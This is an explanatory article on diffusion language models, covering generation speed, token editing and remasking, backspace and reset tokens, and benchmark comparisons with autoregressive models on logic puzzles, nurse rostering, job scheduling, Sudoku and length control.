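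Speed is the main attraction for many developers. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a version of Google's Gemma 4 that refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 20 tokens per forward pass. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, the company's Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster.

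### Taking a token back

The basic diffusion model can fill in tokens in any order, but it can't change them afterward. Many of these models also work in blocks. LLaDA2.1, from the Chinese company Ant Group, typically fills in 32 tokens at a time, then freezes them and moves on to the next block to the right. Like an autoregressive model, it can't go back and add a clue at the start of a detective story unless it has a way to reopen finished blocks.

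*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added *editing*. In every round, the model also re-predicts the tokens already in the block, and software replaces a token if the model gives a different one a high enough probability. An optional mode extends this to earlier blocks.

The weakness of editing is that a model can detect a mistake without giving any one correction a high probability. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) gives the example "He felt very purple." The smaller version of LLaDA2.1 gives "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", get only 0.12 and 0.11. Neither reaches the threshold of 0.5 needed to replace the word, so "purple" stays.

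Yao's alternative is *remasking*, which turns a doubtful token back into a blank so the model can fill it in later, when more of the surrounding text is in place. On one question whose answer was Jon Kitna, editing replaced "Jon" with "Kit", the first part of the surname, and lost the first name. With remasking, the model blanked uncertain tokens six times and produced the full name.

Editing and remasking still leave errors. On a set of Chinese school maths problems, Yao found that about 80% of LLaDA2.1's errors came after correct reasoning, when the model garbled the final answer. Remasking repaired 59% of these. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) attributes some of the problem to training, because the model learned to correct random wrong tokens, but its own mistakes are fluent and plausible.

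Autoregressive models can learn to delete text too. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) trained a model with a *backspace* token that removes the previous token. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes models that write a *reset* token when an answer turns harmful and then start again, so the user gets only the new attempt. This cut Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 6.1% to 1.5%.

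After a reset, the abandoned text stays in the model's input, so it works much like a short reasoning trace. But if a backspace removes every sign of the deleted token, the input is the same as it was before the mistake. Greedy decoding would then produce the same token again, so the model needs random sampling to choose a different one.

### Puzzles with many interacting rules

In *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with the autoregressive Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both on the same 30,000 examples of each of three tasks: solving logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house; assigning nurses to shifts; and finding the fastest schedule for jobs that share machines.

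| Model and method | Logic puzzles | Nurse shifts | Job schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.6% | 13.8% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best result with search or feedback | 36.6% | 14.8% | 71.2% |
| LLaDA-8B, filling one blank at a time | 78.4% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, with extra search | 90.4% | 76.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 24.4% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a reasoning trace | 73.2% | 86.0% | 77.0% |

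Most of LLaDA's lead on the logic puzzles and nurse shifts comes from the basic version, which never changes a cell after filling it. It can start with the cells that the clues settle most clearly, while Llama has to start at the top left.

The extra search uses the model's average confidence in the remaining blanks. If confidence is low near the end of a logic puzzle or nurse roster, the software starts again, tries several values for each blank, looks three steps ahead and follows the most promising branch. It also undoes an entry that lowers confidence. But on the logic puzzles, a version that searched without undoing anything scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for the full method. Undoing entries mainly saved computation. A separate remasking method raised the basic score only from 78.4% to 79.2%. Taking tokens back therefore mattered much less than order and search. For the job schedules,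 the software generated ten candidate schedules when confidence was low and kept the fastest, so that gain isn't evidence for revision either.

Revising every answer can make results worse. On the nurse shifts, applying the correction procedure to every roster reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 57.4%, while applying it only to low-confidence rosters raised accuracy to 76.4%. Some autoregressive models also became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers.

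#### How fair the comparison is

The two models are about the same size, and Jeon and colleagues matched most of the training settings. Both models solved almost none of the puzzles before this training. The researchers also let Llama retry up to three times, using a program that identified exactly which clues its answer broke. This raised its score on the logic puzzles by only two points, but Llama had not been trained to use such feedback.

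But the models differ in more than writing order. They started from different pretrained networks, and LLaDA was trained to fill random blanks while Llama was trained only to continue text from left to right. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) kept the architecture and data the same and found that diffusion has an advantage when data are scarce. Hiding different tokens turns one text into many training examples. Jeon and colleagues repeated their examples for up to 50 rounds of training, so LLaDA may have benefited from this variety as well as from its freedom to write in a different order.

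The format suits LLaDA too, because every answer is a grid of known size with one token per cell. Llama needs less computation because it can reuse stored keys and values, while LLaDA processes the text again in every round.

The comparison's biggest weakness is that Llama had to fill in the grid immediately and wasn't trained to write out its reasoning. GPT-5.4 also writes from left to right, and its score on the logic puzzles rose from 24.4% to 73.2% when it used a reasoning trace. It had no special training on these puzzles, though it is probably far larger than LLaDA. Writing in a fixed order is evidently a serious handicap when the answer has to come first, but reasoning in writing beforehand removes much of that handicap. A fairer test would train Llama on worked solutions as well as finished grids.

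#### General-purpose models

Diffusion has much less of an advantage among general-purpose models. Bie and colleagues compared the larger LLaDA2.1 with two autoregressive models, Ling-flash-2.0 and Qwen3-30B. On the original version of the logic puzzles, LLaDA2.1 scored 88.9%, Ling 87.6% and Qwen 91.0%. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, such as those on length and format, LLaDA2.1 scored 83.6%, Ling 81.2% and Qwen 83.7%. The models differ in size and training, so small gaps mean little, but there is no sign that generating text in a fixed order holds back Ling or Qwen on these tests.

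Diffusion models did somewhat better on Sudoku. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a LLaDA model with 100 billion parameters solved 78 of 100 puzzles without special training, compared with 63 for an autoregressive Qwen3 model with 80 billion. Among smaller models, Dream-7B, a diffusion model, solved nine, and the autoregressive Qwen3-8B solved none. Again, the models differ in more than writing order.

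*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of model more cleanly, using the same data, computing budget and hardware for both. However, the models have fewer than 200 million parameters, and the study judges their text only qualitatively, so it can't establish how well either kind handles constraints.

### Length and counting

Being able to write an answer in any order helps a model when the easier parts don't come first. It doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks or a reliable way to count.

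Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, give the question "How many words are in your response?" as an example of autoregressive models failing to plan ahead. A diffusion model would have an advantage because it could fill in the number last. But it would still have to count the words rather than the blanks, since each blank holds a token, which may be only part of a word.

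Diffusion models have their own problem with length. Someone has to choose how many blanks the model gets, and a short answer leaves some unused. In training examples, developers often fill the leftover positions with copies of the token that marks the end of a text. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) finds that models then learn to predict this token too readily and stop too early. A diffusion model asked for a 1,000-word essay may therefore write too little, even though it could have written the ending first.
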